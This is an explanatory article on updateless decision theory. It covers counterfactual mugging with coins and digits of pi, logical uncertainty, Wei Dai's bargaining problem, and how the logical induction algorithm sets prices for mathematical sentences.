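# Logical updatelessness for computationally bounded agents

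## Updateless choice and uncertainty about mathematics

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for situations in which others can predict what an agent will do. In most theories of choice, an agent revises its beliefs in light of the evidence and then picks the action that looks best. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that specifies what to do for every observation it might receive. It picks the policy that looks best according to its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it observes.

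Wei Dai first set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Much of the later work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), institute researchers Soares and Fallenstein point to forerunners in philosophy, including David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies.

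The theory of updateless choice is fairly clear when an agent learns how a coin fell, but much less clear when it learns the result of a calculation, because before doing the mathematics, the agent may have no sensible beliefs with which to judge policies. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they constantly learn both kinds of things.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which uses stakes of $100 and $10,000. The version here uses the $10 and $100 stakes from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads,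 and Omega is asking for the $10.

From the point of view of someone who has not seen the coin, the two policies compare like this:

Pay on heads: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

Refuse on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

The paying policy is worth $45 more in expectation. However, an agent that updates, meaning that it conditions its probabilities on what it has seen, refuses to pay after heads. It now gives tails a probability of zero, so it no longer counts the $100, and paying is worth −$10 while refusing is worth $0. Agents that follow either of the two leading decision theories also refuse. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good a sign each action would be. An updateless agent pays because it chooses using its prior, which gives tails a probability of ½.

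Many people find this absurd, and Nesov's version does not make it easier to accept. The offer will never come again, and the coin is deterministic, so there is almost no parallel world in which another copy of the agent collects. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent should commit to paying if it can do so beforehand, but they disagree about whether an agent that never had that chance should pay.

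One argument for paying anyway uses a symmetrical variant, which Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it came up with independently. Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent ends up $90 ahead in both cases. An agent that updates gets nothing, because it sees a request for $10 and a reward that depends on a branch it has ruled out. Ignoring the branch that did not happen can therefore lose an agent money in the branch that did. This does not settle the original case, where a defender of updateless choice still has to accept that an agent who sees heads and pays is $10 poorer, while the gain belongs to a version of the agent that does not exist.

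Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as an equivalent problem, and it doesn't need an eccentric being with money to give away. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice but cannot see her face, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar every time she draws high, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say ½, and she loses 25 cents a game. To keep Bob from knowing when her card is high, she must also hide her low cards, even though hiding a low card costs her 25 cents that she could save by showing it.

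Whether paying Omega is the best policy depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a box containing Omega and a second predictor, "No-mega". With probability p, No-mega comes out and pays $100 to any agent that would have refused Omega; otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 100p dollars, so paying is the better policy only while p is below 9/29, or about 31%. UDT selects a policy based on the prior, so it does not always recommend paying, and an agent whose prior is bad cannot fix the policy later by adopting better beliefs.

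### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai described the agent as a program that receives a string containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output. For each possible output, the agent considers what would follow if the program returned that output on that input. The agent never updates its beliefs as a separate step. Demski and colleagues write this first version, UDT 1.0, as a formula:

action on observing o = argmaxₐ E[ u | I do a on observing o ]

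Here u is the agent's utility, a ranges over the actions open to it when it observes o, and E is the expected value under the prior. EDT conditions on both the observation and the action, while UDT 1.0, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it, drops the observation. In the mugging, the expected utility given "I pay on observing heads" is $45, because paying on heads is correlated with Omega predicting it under the prior. Without that correlation, the $100 would not enter the calculation. Dai said explicitly that the agent must believe its output and Omega's prediction tend to match.

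UDT 1.0 has a flaw that appears when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter has the agent press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is its second try, and has it press again. The agent earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it mixes them. It knows these terms throughout.

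Plainly it should press green. But UDT 1.0 optimises one press at a time and treats the other as something to have beliefs about. Say the agent gives probability q to its having pressed red on the other try, and say its choice now tells it nothing about that. Red is then worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so red wins whenever q is above two thirds. An agent that starts out three-quarters sure that it is a red-presser will press red. If it believes the same thing on both tries, it proves itself right and loses $5 by it. (Had the experimenter not told it which try it was on, both presses would have been responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would have chosen green.)

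Dai's repair, in 2010, was to choose everything at once. UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy:

policy = argmax over π of E[ u | my policy is π ]

In the button game, the agent compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and chooses the policy of pressing green on both tries. Each policy specifies both presses, so no belief about "the other press" can make the choice worse.

The repair requires a lot of computation. For example, an agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions could see 1,024 different sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies for that single choice, a number with 309 digits. Demski and Garrabrant remark that it is odd for the agent's earlier and less capable self to have to search a far larger space than any later self would. This is a serious objection to the repair for every agent except an idealised one with unlimited computing power.

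### Reflective consistency

The main reason to want an agent to behave like this is that, the evening before the toss, an updating agent would itself spend money to stop its future self from using its current decision rule. It can foresee that it will refuse to pay on heads, and that Omega will therefore pay it nothing on tails. Its expected gain is $45 if it is bound to paying and $0 if it isn't, so it should be willing to give up to $45 to someone who offers to bind it. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits a much larger sum if it turns Omega down.

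An agent is reflectively consistent when it would not want to replace its own way of deciding. The updating agent fails this condition, but the updateless agent meets it, at least in this problem, because it already does what it would have bound itself to do. Demski and colleagues treat reflective consistency as a condition of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. It also matters in practice for AI. A machine that can edit its own code can change how it decides, and whatever its designers had established about its old way of deciding may not hold for the new one.

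Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent cannot solve the problem by binding itself whenever the need arises. If it rewrites itself at some time t, it will do well in problems of this sort that begin after t, but as badly as before in those that began earlier. Suppose that in the mugging Omega predicts the agent by scanning it. As the LessWrong article on UDT explains, a CDT agent will agree to bind itself before the scan, since the scan will then copy an agent that pays. After the scan it will decline, even if no one has seen the coin, because nothing it does now can alter the scan. An EDT agent will agree until it sees the coin. Neither will agree after seeing the coin, and in Nesov's story the agent doesn't hear of the game until then.

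Reflective consistency is a good reason to build an updateless agent, or to become one before the coin toss. It is a weaker argument for someone who has already seen heads and never made any commitment, because that person can accept every step of the argument and still keep the $10.

### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

All of these calculations assumed a prior. This is harmless for a fair coin, because everyone knows what to believe before it lands, but it is less clear what prior an agent should have about mathematics.

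*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which they have not worked out. They could settle the question about pi by reasoning alone, but not the result of the coin toss. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, but that one has not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty.

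Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, in the logician's sense in which anything implies a truth, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, every theorem gets probability 1, however long its proof. This property is called logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty as early as 1950. Leonard Savage, another statistician, wrote that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit first to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quotes this passage at the head of his own paper on the problem.

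Nobody reasons like that. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit gives probability ½ to its being odd and about 10% to its being a 7. But there is an argument for requiring omniscience. Suppose that person will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is odd. Someone who has calculated that the digit is even can sell them the ticket and keep the 50 cents at no risk. Demski and Garrabrant note that a reasoner would have to know all the consequences of its beliefs to be safe from every bet of this kind. Faster hardware would not make this possible. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Any reasoner that runs on a computer will therefore have beliefs that are incoherent in some way, and the open question is which kinds of incoherence are tolerable. Logical induction,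 a method that refines the probabilities of mathematical sentences day by day, is the best-known answer.

Dai's agent is not logically omniscient, so it cannot be certain what follows from its own choices. He gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to assign probabilities to the possible consequences, and listed how the subroutine would work as an open problem.

Uncertainty about mathematics is a harder problem for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. Omega can use the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that has not computed the digit, and gives each parity probability ½, has the same reason to bind itself as it had before the coin toss. Once it has computed the digit, it has the same reason to refuse as it had after the toss. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains that before the calculation the agent trades off worlds in which the digit is odd against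 worlds in which it is even. Afterwards it gives weight to only one kind, so its earlier and later selves are in effect pursuing different goals. The case for being updateless therefore seems to apply unchanged to uncertainty about mathematics.

The prior does not carry over to uncertainty about mathematics. A logically omniscient prior is useless because it already assigns probability 1 to the digit's true parity, which leaves no other branch to care about. Garrabrant (2017) observes in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that, in the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be, and its later selves need only follow instructions. An agent that learns mathematics must instead choose its policy at the start, when it is less capable than it will be later. It can be updateless about what it has not yet computed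 only if its early beliefs leave the digit's parity open and are still good enough to tell a wise policy from a foolish one.

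## The same offer with a digit of pi in place of a coin

Logical counterfactual mugging is Omega's offer with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. Vladimir Nesov set it out in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a sequel to his original post. In a version with stakes of $10 and $100, Omega chooses a distant digit of pi, say the 10,000th, and calculates it. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid had the digit been even, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The 10,000th digit after the decimal point is an 8, so Omega asks for the $10.

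Omega knows the digit before it approaches the agent. The agent doesn't know it at first and gives each parity probability ½. In Nesov's version, the agent learns of the game and of the 8 at the same moment. In the harsher version that people took up in 2012, the agent has to settle how it will decide before it can compute the digit, but it can compute the digit easily by the time Omega asks for the money. It has then checked the 8 for itself and is no longer uncertain when it decides whether to hand over the $10.

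Nesov's post grew out of an argument with Wei Dai, who at first saw no reason why an agent shouldn't act on its own calculations. Dai imagined an agent that pays if it computes an odd digit and refuses if it computes an even one. This agent seems to do well in both cases. If the digit is odd, Omega's simulation of the agent will compute an odd digit and pay, so the agent gets its reward. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $10. Nesov replied that Omega instead predicts what the agent would do if the digit were even, and this agent would refuse.

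### What Omega has to compute

With a coin, Omega's method is easy to describe. Omega runs the agent's program with "heads" as input instead of "tails" and checks the output. But a program that calculates a digit of pi will get the true digit every time Omega runs it.

Nesov proposed that Omega edit the agent's program. Dai's agent runs a program that amounts to "if this digit is odd, pay". The 10,001st digit is 5, so the unedited program pays. Omega replaces the test for oddness with "false" and runs the edited program, which does not pay. This involves no contradiction, as Nesov told a worried commenter. Omega replaces one piece of the program with another, which produces a different but valid program. It does not make the procedure for calculating pi return a wrong answer.

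Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, and it is hard to know which part of the agent's program to change. Dai asked whether Omega could also work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov thought the same idea applied, but that the change would be much harder to make, because nearly everything an agent knows is connected to the evenness of small numbers, which isn't true of a distant digit of pi. Dai concluded that a program's source code doesn't settle what the program would do if the digit were different, and that the answer depends on how someone happened to write Omega. Two agents that behave alike in every real situation could then fare differently, because Omega could find the relevant part of one program and miss it in the other. An agent that knew Omega's code would want to rewrite its own code to suit it. Dai also concluded that if problems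 of this kind count as tests of reflective consistency, no decision theory passes.

He also pointed out a way around the difficulty. Omega can run the agent's program on a message saying that the digit is even. What the agent would do if told this certainly has a definite answer, even if what it would do if the digit were even may not. This works well for an agent that believes Omega. But an agent that checks the digit will find that the message is false, and a commenter called jacobt objected in 2012 that what it would have done "had the digit been even and had it verified this" is then undefined.

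One reply to jacobt suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, "the digit is even" implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses. But one of these implications may have a much shorter proof, and Omega could use that one. This rule gives strange results when the digit is easy to calculate, because the shortest proof may then rely on the digit's value and have nothing to do with the agent.

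A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) gave a more exact model. The agent can find only short proofs. Omega can also find medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Proving whether the digit is even or odd takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the $100 if it can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays". For each of its two actions, the agent looks for a short proof of that action's payoff in the even case and in the odd case, then adds the two payoffs.

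The agent finds that paying yields −$10 and $100, a total of $90. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded an agent that refuses, which would require a medium proof that if the digit is even, the agent pays. But Omega can also prove by simulation that this agent refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit is odd. No medium proof can show this, so the agent pays.

The commenter then found a flaw in this. The agent doesn't know that the digit is hard. It cannot prove that there is no medium proof that the digit is odd. If there is one, Omega can prove anything about the even case and will reward everybody. The agent pays only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. Demski thought that an agent that uses probabilities might do better, since it could guess from experience that a digit was hard without proving it.

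None of this is a general account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of agents that model themselves as part of their environment, still describes such suppositions as "not yet mathematically well-defined". A critic can therefore fairly say that logical counterfactual mugging is underspecified until someone states which calculation Omega performs.

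### The argument for paying

In March 2012 Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it), who helped invent the symmetrical variant of the mugging, asked *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* In his argument, an AI binds itself by writing a successor program, P, that will face the mugging, and the AI will collect whatever P wins. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI has to decide only whether P should pay if Omega asks. Deciding that it should amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even, which is worth $45 in expectation, as it was with the coin.

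An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will take this bet, so it will write a P that pays. If an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have bound itself to do, then it should pay even after it has calculated the digit.

Nesov objected that P doesn't have to commit to one answer, because it could calculate the digit and respond to the result. Slepnev thought for a while that this refuted his argument, but another commenter showed that it doesn't. Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so "pay if asked" and "pay if asked and the digit is even" are the same instruction.

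Slepnev found his own conclusion startling. By the time P pays, the digit may look as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To keep paying, P would need what he called a "logical prior", a set of weights for how much to care about each way the mathematics might have turned out. P would inherit these weights from its makers and never change them. Slepnev was not sure that anyone should accept bargains that help copies of themselves in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. In another discussion, he allowed that the argument might show only that it is strange to represent uncertainty about mathematics with probabilities.

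He put the tension more sharply in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A "stupid" agent that cannot calculate the digit should pay, while a "smart" agent that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a stupid agent that gets to write a smart one will write one that pays, so the smart agent that refuses is not reflectively consistent.

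An agent can pay Omega and still use arithmetic in other decisions. Slepnev wanted it to pay in the mugging but calculate the digit when offered a straight bet on its parity. Suppose it wins $10 for naming the right parity and loses $10 for naming the wrong one. Under its early beliefs, naming "odd" without calculating is worth $0 in expectation, while calculating first is worth $10 whether the digit is odd or even. An agent that pays Omega because of those beliefs would therefore also calculate the digit here.

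The $45 figure depends on how Omega chose the digit. Several commenters pointed out that an Omega that seeks out even digits would only ever collect money. If Omega picks a digit it already knows to be even with probability s, and otherwise picks one at random, paying is worth 45 − 55s dollars, which is positive only when s is below 9/11, or about 82%. Slepnev responded by imagining an agent that cares about only one world, where Omega's program has always named the millionth digit, so the agent is uncertain only about pi.

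Even then, the early probabilities need not be ½. Suppose the offer depends on whether the first digit of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, is even or odd, and Omega's reward is cut to $9. An agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ will value paying at −50 cents. But the first digits of large powers tend to be low, a pattern called Benford's law. An agent that knows this will give an even first digit a probability of only about 39%, and will value paying at about $1.57. The digit is a 2, so an agent that pays loses $10. How much mathematics the agent should know when it fixes its policy is a separate problem, and the argument from writing a successor doesn't settle it.

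### The argument for refusing

Nesov's 2009 post defended the analogy between the digit and the coin, but by 2012 he was arguing against it. He said that when an agent learns how a coin fell, it learns which of the possible worlds it is in, and the other world still exists and matters just as much. Learning a digit of pi instead tells the agent which worlds exist. In his view, the other case "doesn't exist and has zero value", and there is no one in it to collect the $100.

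This is a particular problem for UDT, which was designed for an agent with enough computing power to work out in advance what every possible world contains. Such an agent uses its observations only to find its place among those worlds. A commenter on Slepnev's post explained that it can therefore value a policy once and for all, while an agent still learning mathematics can't, because each result changes what its policies are worth. When P is asked for money, the request already implies that the digit is even, so the reward for paying is zero. From the AI's point of view when it wrote P, the same policy was worth $45. The commenter did not know how to balance these two points of view, but thought the answer in this puzzle was "don't pay up".

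The strength of this argument depends on whether the coin could really have landed the other way. If physics is deterministic, it could not have. Even then, somebody who saw the coin fall heads can describe a world in which it fell tails without contradicting themselves, and nobody can do the same for a different digit. But an agent that hasn't calculated the digit can't find the contradiction, so it can't use this difference when it writes its successor. Another of Slepnev's commenters imagined an ordinary object in a safe whose combination is the answer to a sum. From outside the safe, not knowing what is in it feels exactly the same as not knowing the answer.

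Dai had already suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require believing mathematics could have been different. If Omega makes its prediction by altering a copy of the agent, then an agent whose calculation returns "even" might be that copy. The digit may really be odd, and paying in the simulation may be earning the real agent $100. The agent then has ordinary uncertainty about where it is and what has happened to its code. This works only if the agent can't tell that someone has tampered with its arithmetic.

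Someone who wants to refuse has a coherent view of what there is to care about, but they have no answer to Slepnev's example of an AI that holds the same view, can't calculate the digit, and would still write a successor that pays.

### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

Slepnev had taken his question from Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, posted a week earlier. Dai's problem has two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi, builds a universe according to the result, and puts one of the agents in charge.

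| Millionth digit | What the universe can produce | Who gets control | Result if it keeps control | Result if it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples | Staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser has checked it. The staple maximiser now asks for the universe. Before either of them knew the digit, it says, they would both have agreed that whoever got control would hand it over. For the paperclip maximiser, the comparison would have been:

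No deal: ½ × 10¹⁰ + ½ × 0 = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips

Deal: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips

In expectation, the deal gives the paperclip maximiser ten billion times as many paperclips and the other side ten billion times as many staples. But the two sides never made the deal, and keeping it now would leave the paperclip maximiser with no paperclips.

Dai's problem has an advantage over the mugging because its set-up makes sense without anyone in it having to predict behaviour in an impossible case. The paperclip maximiser may well want to know whether the staple maximiser would have handed over control had the digit been even, but Dai regarded that as part of solving the problem. In the mugging, one must settle what Omega does before there is a problem to solve. Slepnev wasn't convinced that this made much difference, since the paperclip maximiser can't tell whether the offer is fair without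 considering the impossible world.

Nesov first said that the paperclip maximiser should take "the whole pie", because the two agents can coordinate on anything they both know, they both know the digit, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer in return. Dai asked him to suppose that Omega had explained the set-up before the paperclip maximiser could calculate the digit, and had offered to replace the maximiser with an agent that would hand over control. Accepting looks right, for the reason given above. According to Dai, UDT 1.0 would accept the offer. He said that UDT2, another of his proposals, in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of an action, would hand over control without being replaced. He asked which decision theory would reject the offer if both are mistaken.

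Nesov had no such theory. He tried describing the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Before the agents know the digit, each would most like to keep control if it wins while the other would hand control over, but each prefers that both would hand it over rather than both keep it. Once they know the digit, the winner chooses between 0 and 10¹⁰, and the loser gets nothing whatever it does. Learning the digit therefore lowers what both can expect, whatever the digit is, and Nesov thought there ought to be some way to get the 10²⁰. He changed his mind more than once during the discussion and ended by saying he no longer knew the right decision. Dai said he was in a similar state.

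Slepnev offered a reason to cooperate that doesn't involve impossible worlds. About half of all distant digits of pi are even, so an agent that might meet many Omegas, each with a different digit, does better if it always hands over control. He admitted that this was cheating. Nesov objected that it solves a different problem, how to divide all the possible pies, when the question was how to divide this one.

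Dai worried about how far to take the staple maximiser's reasoning. If the paperclip maximiser must honour deals that it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps it must also honour those it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. He also had in mind a practical case where two people build an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They could fix a weighted average of what each of them wants now, while they still don't know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it could serve either of them. Or they could enter their goals separately and let the AI work out the weights once it knows more. The weights they choose now will probably look wrong later. But if they wait, one of them may turn out to have all the bargaining power, and the deal that both would have welcomed beforehand will no longer be available.

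### The logical counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the symmetrical variant of the mugging, also has a logical version. Omega tells the agent whether the digit is even or odd, asks for $10 either way, and pays $100 if the agent would also have paid on hearing the opposite. As with the coin, always paying earns $90 and never paying earns nothing.

The wording avoids much of the trouble about what Omega computes. In LessWrong's statement of the coin version, Omega predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way "and you were told it was tails". With a digit, Omega can make the same prediction by running the agent's program on a false message, without supposing that any part of mathematics is different. An agent that can check the digit could exploit this by refusing when Omega's message is true and paying when it is false, and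 so collect $100 instead of $90.

For an agent that believes Omega, this version answers the objection about impossible worlds. The $90 arrives in the real world, so an agent that ignores the impossible case because nobody lives there ends up poorer. But this answer doesn't carry over to the original offer. In Demski's terms, the prisoner's dilemma version is "all-upside" because the agent that makes the choice also receives the gain. The mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gain goes to another possible self, one that the agent making the choice no longer believes in. A selfish agent could pay in the first case just because it takes its response to one message as good evidence of its response to the other. It would have no such reason to pay in the second, so someone can accept the whole argument about the prisoner's dilemma and still refuse to pay the $10 in the mugging.

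Demski suspected that all-upside and mixed-upside cases need separate treatment. In an all-upside case, the agent comes out ahead whatever probabilities it started with. In a mixed-upside case, whether it comes out ahead depends on those probabilities, and the right ones are much less clear for a digit of pi than for a coin.

### Poker and secrets

Problems with this structure also arise in everyday life, without Omega. Scott Garrabrant gives two examples in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). One is keeping a secret. Someone who refuses to answer only when they have something to hide gives themselves away by refusing. To keep a secret, they must also sometimes refuse when they have none, and put up with seeming rude or evasive for the sake of a situation they are not in. The other is poker, where a player who wants to hide a strong hand has to play some weak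 hands the same way, at a cost.

Alice and Bob's card game shows how this extends to mathematics. Alice loses money when Bob suspects that she has a high card, so she does best to hide low cards too, at a cost of 25 cents each time. A computer could deal the cards with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting number. Neither player can predict the output. When Alice gets a low card, that result follows mathematically from the program and its starting number, so she gives up 25 cents for the sake of a high card that was as impossible as an odd 10,000th digit of pi. Hardly anyone would tell her to play differently for that reason. Bob only has to know how she plays, which doesn't require him to modify her program or reason about false mathematics.

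Alice's choice is easier to accept than paying Omega, partly because most card players play many hands, so a habit of hiding low cards eventually gains them more than it loses. In a single game against a stranger, Alice has a reason to hide her low card only if Bob is very good at working out her strategy.

Garrabrant also gives a simpler version in which the agent knows a bit, b, that its predictor does not, but is weaker than the predictor in every other respect. The agent can take $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, R, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever b is 0. An agent that updates on b always takes the $10, because there is no reward when b is 0, and when b is 1 its choice can't change what it would have done if b were 0. It therefore ends up with $10. An agent that takes the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 can expect ½ × 5 + ½ × (10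 + R) dollars, which is more than $10 whenever R is above $5.

Before it learns b, the first agent would want to commit to taking the $5 when b is 0. Garrabrant considers it a bad sign for any decision theory if an agent using it wants to change how it decides. In ordinary probability theory, the agent can fix this by going back to its prior over b and choosing a policy from there. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same when the agent has worked out b by reasoning.

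## How logical induction works and why it leaves no usable prior

The agent in Garrabrant's example takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. Whether the agent can go back to a prior depends on how the algorithm sets these probabilities and how each day's probabilities relate to the next day's.

### Theorems, prices and traders

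Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as a stock market. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ) for a sentence φ, is the probability the inductor assigns to φ that day. If a share of "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" costs 50 cents, the inductor assigns that sentence a probability of ½.

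The market learns mathematics from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The list is always finite. Every theorem eventually appears on it, but some may take a very long time, and the inductor is meant to have good prices before then.

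A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It doesn't have to take the meaning of the sentences into account. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, ¬¬φ. If φ is 4 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.04 shares of φ and sells 0.04 shares of ¬¬φ. The two sentences are either both true or both false, so the trader makes money whatever φ means.

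A trader's performance has to be measured before anyone knows which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its shares in every "world" that is still open. A world labels every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the theorems on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount in any open world on any day, but can rise above every limit.

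Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $50 by then, which is the most it could lose. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the list never settles. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but do not prove φ or ψ individually. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

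A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. This criterion is much weaker than requiring beliefs that nobody could ever bet against successfully, which would take logical omniscience. It excludes traders that take too long to compute, and it allows efficient traders to win a limited amount.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

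Traders react to the day's prices, so the algorithm has to find prices that still make sense after the traders react. This isn't always possible, because some traders can make money whatever the price is. For example, suppose a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader buys it for less than it is worth. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the trader is selling something worthless.

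Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there must then be a price in between at which it does neither. To find such prices for many sentences at once, they define an adjustment:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices

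Selling counts as buying a negative number, and the new price cannot go below $0 or above $1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit. For example, a trader that orders 0.6 − p shares at price p orders none when the price is 60 cents. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices so close to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total less than $1 over all days.

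This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm therefore combines them into one trader, the "trading firm", which on day n includes the first n traders on a fixed list. It runs each of them with every whole-dollar budget and scales down any trade that might lose more than the budget. The trader in position k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total.

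If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because even a small share of an unlimited gain would eventually outweigh the other traders' limited losses. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The resulting prices are a compromise between the traders. Suppose one trader orders 0.6 − p shares, another orders 0.9 − p, and the first has twice the weight. Their orders cancel when p is 0.7, so the price is 70 cents.

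### What the criterion guarantees

A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input n proves it for that input, but this may take until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability the inductor gives on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches 1 as n grows. If the market kept selling such sentences for 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, make 10 cents and repeat this, never risking more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the next ones.

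The inductor also learns sensible odds when it can't find a pattern. For digits of pi so distant that no efficient method can predict them, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader that bought the share every time would win $1 on about one share in ten, an average profit of 2 cents a share. The same argument puts the price of "this digit is even" at about 50 cents. Once the deductive process has settled a digit, the price of a sentence about it goes to $0 or $1. The earlier 50-cent price is promising for an updateless agent, since the case for paying in the logical counterfactual mugging starts from a probability of ½.

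A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. Its current price for a sentence comes to match the price it expects to assign later. Even if it now assigns φ a low probability, its probability for φ, conditional on later being more than 95% sure of φ, is at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues have to blur the 95% threshold slightly because a sentence can refer to its own future price. If a sentence states that its price next year will be below 50 cents, then learning that the price will be 50 cents or more is a reason to reject it.

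This is trust in later beliefs, which is different from trust in later decisions. In the mugging, an agent can be sure its later self will calculate the digit correctly and still want to stop that self from refusing to pay.

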